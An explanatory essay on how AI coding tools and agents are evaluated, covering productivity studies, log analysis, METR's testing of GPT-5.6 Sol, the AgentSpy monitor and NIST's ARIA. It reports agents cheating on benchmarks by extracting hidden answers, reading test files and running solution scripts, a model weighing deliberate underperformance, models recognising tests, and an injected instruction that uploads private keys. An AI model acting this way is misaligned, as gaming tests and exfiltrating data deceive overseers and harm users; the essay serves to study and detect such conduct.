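The app's drivers slow one another down equally, but at work an AI tool may benefit one person while it burdens a colleague. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the code.

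The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
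|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

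It is less clear what the company lost. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But such measures miss faults that surface later and code that is hard to maintain. Reviewing also teaches developers how their colleagues' code works, and a count of reversed changes would not show whether they were learning less. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed automated tests, so careful human review can catch many problems that tests miss.

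Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. It is harder to say how much of the increase AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of other developers at the company in the same months. Their main estimate is that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level. They regard the company as an unusually favourable case. It put no limit on AI spending, and the average monthly bill for one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

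Light review also occurs in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in the projects it studied closed without any explicit review. Projects approved these pull requests faster and with less scrutiny when they came from developers with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. A cautious project would do the reverse, because those developers are the least likely to know what else a change might break.

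### More code, fewer extra releases

Reviewing is one of several steps between writing code and having software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched AI users with similar developers. They measured coding activity by commits, or saved sets of changes. Autocomplete tools raised commits by 40%. Adding coding agents that a developer directs step by step brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

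The gains shrank at each later stage. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the 180% increase in coding activity led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage. The measured benefit of the same tools therefore depends heavily on whether an evaluator counts commits, projects, releases or hours of use.

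Demirer and colleagues think the reason is that people remain the bottleneck in the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the work needs both in fixed proportions, like a bicycle that needs two wheels and gains nothing from a third. A standard formula shows what 0.25 implies. If AI's contribution *a* and human effort *h* both start at 1 and have equal weight,

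output = (½*a*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If *a* rises by 180%, to 2.8, and *h* stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but they show how a very large gain in one step can produce a gain of roughly the size Demirer and colleagues measured in releases. More human effort, or AI that can take over the human steps, would raise the limit.

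In an earlier experiment, in 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 real tasks and randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it. This result is now dated, because it concerns models from early 2025, and it covers only people working on mature projects. Later figures from He and colleagues fit it fairly well in one respect. In code repositories from before 2022, AI raised output by about 12%, which was not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer ones. They also found that the gain kept growing for at least nine months after a developer started using AI, so a short trial could miss much of it.

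The developers in METR's trial also wrongly believed that AI had made them 20% faster. They could watch the tool produce code in seconds, but they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without it. Better models won't necessarily correct this misjudgement.

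## Evaluations that record more than the output

METR could tell that AI had slowed developers down only because it timed their tasks. An evaluator who wants to know more about an AI agent than whether it succeeded also has to record more than its output. The easiest place to start is the log that most harnesses already keep.

### Checking a score against the log

People use benchmark scores to decide which agents to release, buy or fund. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the reasoning from score to decision into three inferences and collects cases in which each one failed.

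| Inference | Their name for the threat | A failure that logs revealed |
|---|---|---|
| The score reflects the agent's ability | Internal validity | Web agents found a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face and copied them |
| The ability will be useful at work | External validity | Pop-ups and tests for human visitors stopped web agents that were otherwise improving |
| The agent is safe to use | Safety evaluation | Agents charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount |

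Scores can also be too low. In one cybersecurity test, researchers raised an agent's performance by 10% just by installing software that its harness lacked. In another benchmark, a scoring bug lowered the measured performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

Kirgis and colleagues tried their approach on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database and has to follow a written policy. The benchmark has 50 tasks. Its usual score, pass^5, is the share of tasks that an agent would complete in all five attempts. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt at every task would score only about 33% (0.8⁵).

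The researchers used results from 13 models to look for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that more capable agents failed more often, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. Two language models then read logs of failed runs alongside the policy and the answer key, and people checked each task by hand. The researchers concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy prohibited, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

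On the 25 remaining tasks, the average pass^5 was 40.0%, compared with 20.8% on all 50. But dropping tasks that agents fail will raise any score, whether or not the tasks are flawed. Based on the two averages, agents scored only 1.6% on the dropped tasks, so the correction is valid only if the researchers judged those tasks correctly. Researchers at Amazon had independently checked the same benchmark and reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks, which is fairly good support.

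The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often.

### Scoring runs in which the agent cheated

Reading logs is useful in a benchmark because the benchmark has to predict how an agent will do on other tasks. If the agent copied its answer from a website, its score doesn't show that it can solve a customer's problem whose answer isn't online. When an agent is doing actual work, it is often sensible to object that only the outcome matters, even if the agent reached it by an unexpected route.

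METR's (2026) attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 showed how much this can matter. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

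METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted unfinished work containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

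| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same behavior can produce different time horizons, depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task that takes a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon would therefore be below 16 hours, about 16 hours, or above 16 hours, respectively.

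METR usually counts cheating as failure. This suits someone who wants a working program, because code that gets past a hidden test may be useless to its users. But someone worried about an agent escaping its restrictions would regard finding an exploit as an ability in itself. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

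A second objection is that evaluators should build better benchmarks instead of reading logs, but reading logs is one of the ways benchmarks get better. The answer key in τ-Bench could indeed have been fixed, and METR could hide its tests more carefully. People found these weaknesses by reading what agents had done, though, and more capable agents will probably find others that no designer foresaw.

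### Errors, cost and privacy

Thirteen models attempting 50 tasks five times each produce 3,250 logs, so language models have to do much of the reading, and they make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues treat their own manual review as correct and report how well others identified the 25 flawed tasks in τ-Bench.

| Reviewer | Flawed tasks found | Sound tasks wrongly flagged | Flawed tasks missed |
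|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 9 | 1 |
| Amazon's researchers | 20 | 4 | 5 |

An evaluator who relied on GPT-5 alone would have thrown out 12 sound tasks. The models may also look slightly better here than they are, because the people who checked the tasks already had the models' labels.

How much these errors matter depends on the purpose. An evaluator looking for agents that deleted a database can easily check a few false alarms by hand, but a missed deletion is serious. Both kinds of error matter when estimating how often agents cheat. Kirgis and colleagues recommend writing down exact conditions for each label, then comparing the model's labels with people's on logs not used to develop those conditions. It also helps to compare the labels with the results, because cheating that occurs only in failed runs hasn't inflated the score.

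Using one model to check another need not lead to an endless series of checks, because looking for one specified behaviour in a finished log is much easier than carrying out the task, and people can check a sample of the labels. Grading is also usually cheaper than running the agent, because the grader can read the finished log in one pass, while the agent needs a new request at every step. Refining the grader's instructions means having it read the logs several times, but this often costs less than running the agent again.

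Privacy is a harder problem. An airline agent's logs contain names, travel plans and payment details, and developers worry that published logs would reveal trade secrets or a benchmark's answers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. But removing details can also remove evidence. If a program blanks out every card number, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent refunded the right card. Replacing each card number with its own code, used wherever that number appears, would hide the number and still let the reviewer check the refund.

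### Records kept outside the agent

A harness's log lists the agent's actions but not all of their effects. Suppose an agent has to find the invented references in a bibliography, and it uses a set of instructions that a stranger has tampered with. The instructions tell it to run a script, which uploads the user's private login keys to the stranger's server and then checks the references. The agent's answer is correct, and the log contains only a single command that finished successfully.

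*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain its monitoring tool. To open a file, start another program or connect to a network, a program has to send the operating system a request known as a system call. The tool runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts. Here, the record would show a program opening the private key and then connecting to the stranger's server. Because the script doesn't write the record, it can't leave its actions out unless the operating system has been compromised. ROME's developers first learned of its cryptocurrency mining in a similar way, from a firewall outside the agent.

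For every run, AgentSpy lists the commands, files and network hosts that the agent used and how often it used them. It can then measure how similar two runs are. For each type of resource, it converts the counts to proportions, adds up the smaller proportion for every item, and divides by the sum of the larger ones. If one run makes five-sixths of its connections to one site and one-sixth to another, while a second run divides its connections equally, their similarity is

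(1/2 + 1/6) / (5/6 + 1/2) = 0.5

The researchers ran three models on 77 tasks, three times each. To check the similarity measure, they compared sets of three runs of the same task with sets that included runs of a very different task. The same-task sets were more similar in 92.2% of comparisons. When runs all pass but have low similarity, a developer can use the measure to find which run to inspect.

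In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. Two researchers read AgentSpy's reports on these and flagged 16 for activity unrelated to the task. Eight involved network access nobody had requested, six involved reading the benchmark's test files, and five involved exploring the machine. Some involved more than one of these. In two cases, the agent ran the benchmark's own solution script instead of working out the answer. Both of those cases, and all six that involved reading test files, occurred with DeepSeek's V4 Flash.

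Some of the 16 are debatable. In one, the agent had to identify invented references and searched DuckDuckGo after a scholarly database gave only uncertain matches. Many users would consider the search relevant to the task. System calls record what a program did but not why, so the researchers went back to the agent's own log when the intention was unclear.

AgentSpy can also raise an alert when a program breaks a fixed rule, such as one against opening private keys or contacting hosts that aren't on an approved list. The researchers tested this with five kinds of attack hidden in an agent's instructions, running each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the malicious instruction. AgentSpy detected 14 of those and raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs.

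All four misses were the same attack, which added an outsider's server to the list of places where the project could send its code. The change took place inside the agent's permitted folder and would do harm only when someone later sent code to that server. Because the researchers tried only one example of each kind of attack, the detection rate could be quite different for other examples.

Monitoring didn't measurably slow the agents in any of 12 comparisons, but with ten runs on each side, the researchers could have detected only a large effect. The main limitation of monitoring is that it doesn't show what happens at the other end of a connection. If an agent cancels a flight through an airline's website, the operating system logs a connection to the airline, while a benchmark like SABENCH, which controls the records being changed, would register the cancellation.

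### Access to the model's internals

Two agents can take the same actions for different reasons. In one log that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model considered deliberately doing badly on a test and then answered honestly. Its answers would have been the same if it had never considered this, so the evidence was in its reasoning. That reasoning is useful as evidence only while models reason openly. If developers penalised suspicious reasoning during training, a model might learn to leave it out.

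GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, which reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR couldn't tell from an ordinary pre-release test whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR says that telling the difference would take "deep access to internal systems."

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made an early general case for giving auditors more than inputs and outputs. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes four levels.

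| Level | What an outside evaluator can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as activations (the numbers a model computes while processing an input) |
| De facto white-box | Any test on the model, without copying its parameters |
| White-box | Everything |

An evaluator who suspects that a hiring model uses applicants' gender can change the names on applications and compare the results, which requires only black-box access. With access to activations, the evaluator can also try to erase the information about gender inside the model and see whether its decisions change. Measuring how sensitive the output is to each part of an input may expose a secret trigger phrase that random testing would almost certainly miss. Retraining the model slightly can show whether its safeguards still work afterward.

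Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box evaluation to doing biology without a microscope and say it mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. This understates what black-box evaluation can do, since a tester can give an agent a real task and check what it does. They also argue that internal access reveals harmful abilities regardless of the setting, but acknowledge that the same model can behave very differently in different applications. Both claims can be true if the model keeps the ability everywhere and the setting determines whether it causes harm. But none of the methods they discuss would reveal how much electricity a run used or which meetings an agent deleted.

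Developers have good reasons to limit access. Someone who copies a model's parameters can run it without paying and remove its safeguards, and internal details may help competitors. To limit these risks, Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work at the developer's premises, but they consider this unfeasible for now and propose secure hardware and contracts for remote work. *De facto* white-box access is a reasonable compromise because the parameters never leave the developer's control.

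*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that this avoids some of the risks of deeper access. It also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That seems too strong, because METR observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and a model that recognises a test may act differently in it.

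In practice, evaluators negotiate for access. OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited reasoning and information about internal incidents. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, so METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

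### Starting from the harm

Evaluators can't record everything, and they still have to decide what to look for in the logs, system calls and activations they have. Safety engineers often start with the harm they want to prevent. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who worked with John Knight on the experiment with separately written programs, treats safety as a problem of controlling the whole system, including its operators and managers.

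Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, has four steps. First, the analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. Second, they draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. Third, they ask how each control action could be unsafe. Fourth, they ask what could cause those unsafe actions. The third step considers four standard ways a control action can be unsafe, which a shop could apply to an agent that handles refunds and customer accounts.

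| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taking an action that safety requires | The agent never freezes an account that a thief is using |
| Taking an action that causes a hazard | It refunds a kettle that the customer still has |
| Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order | It sends the refund before the warehouse has opened the box |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | It keeps an account frozen after a fraud check has cleared the customer |

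For the early refund, the analysts might find that the agent treats "parcel received" as "return approved". The evaluator would then know to record when the inspection and refund happen. A test that checked only whether an honest customer received the right amount would pass the agent whether it issued the refund before or after the inspection. The same questions apply to people. A supervisor with two seconds to approve each refund can't provide much control, even if the diagram includes an approval step.

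El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, explain why this kind of analysis and testing are both needed. Risk assessment identifies possible harms beforehand, and evaluation shows whether failures occur and how often. Hazard analysis takes expert time and gives no failure rates. It also misses hazards the analysts don't think of, and they would have had trouble predicting every trick Sol used in METR's tests. Analysts can read the logs afterwards and add any new hazards to the list for the next evaluation.

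### Tests with different kinds of user

Logs and hazard diagrams can't show what users will ask an application or how they will interpret its answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has studied this in a programme called ARIA. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. In model testing, the application answers a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it much as they would in ordinary life.

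*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals or give travel advice. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones, with a spoiler, for example, representing private or dangerous information. Annotators judged 508 conversations, and the red teamers and field testers also answered questionnaires.

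ARIA combines these judgements in a "measurement tree", a method that *Branching Out* (2025) sets out formally. Answers to individual questions feed into scores for annotators and users, which feed into a score for each level of testing and then an overall score. In the examples that NIST (2025) published, scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
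|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications because their tasks differed. In each example, the overall score equals the highest of the three levels, so a good result at one level doesn't offset a bad one at another. Of the three levels, model testing with fixed prompts gave the travel application its lowest score and the meal planner its highest. Part of the difference may come from the questions, because model testing has no users to fill in a questionnaire. The meal prompts were also demanding, with requests for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for a vegetarian, for someone with a nut allergy, and then "the more raw, the better".

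Even the annotators often couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules. In their uncalibrated judgements, they answered "unable to determine" 111 times, "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times. In the calibrated set, they found violations in 49 of 267 judgements, or 18%. Some of the testers were trying to cause violations, so this figure doesn't measure how often violations happen in ordinary use.

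Field testing also didn't establish whether people cooked the recommended meal or took the trip. The questionnaire recorded how likely they said they were to do so. A longer study could follow them to find out, but it would cost more and intrude more on their lives.

NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme isn't meant for oversight or certification. It may be most useful as a model for other evaluators, for whom NIST published a planning manual in September 2026. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day ARIA exercise in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break leading AI systems. The results remained unpublished, so they couldn't inform the public.

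### Testing the version that people will use

A company that wants to know whether its own system is ready needs something more specific than ARIA. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives practical advice. A model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy. An agent could also pay the refund.

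The institute recommends accessing the system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and stored memories, but in an environment where mistakes can't affect live services. These aims can conflict. An imitation payment service makes the test safe, but if it always responds instantly, the tester won't discover that the agent pays twice when the real service is slow. The imitation therefore needs to reproduce delays and errors as well as normal replies.

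Singapore AISI would measure the outcome, the steps that led to it and the cost of each successful task, and would compare what an agent claims to have done with what it did. It also warns against checking steps too rigidly. The order of steps matters when a bank requires an identity check before a transfer. But an agent that only has to update a file may use an unexpected tool without doing anything wrong, so the evaluator should check the file instead of the sequence.

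To set a passing standard, the institute suggests listing failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise. For other failures, an evaluator can compare the system with its previous version or with people doing the same job. A shop might forbid a chatbot from ever disclosing another customer's address, but accept it if it makes no more wrong decisions than the shop's staff.

The more closely a test is tailored to one setting, the less its results apply to others. Singapore AISI lists comparing results between systems as an open problem, along with analysing logs reliably at scale. A good result for one shop's chatbot is weak evidence about another's, even if both use the same model. The result can also go out of date when the shop changes its returns policy or connects a new payment service, so the institute recommends keeping the tests for reuse and continuing to monitor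 the system after launch.
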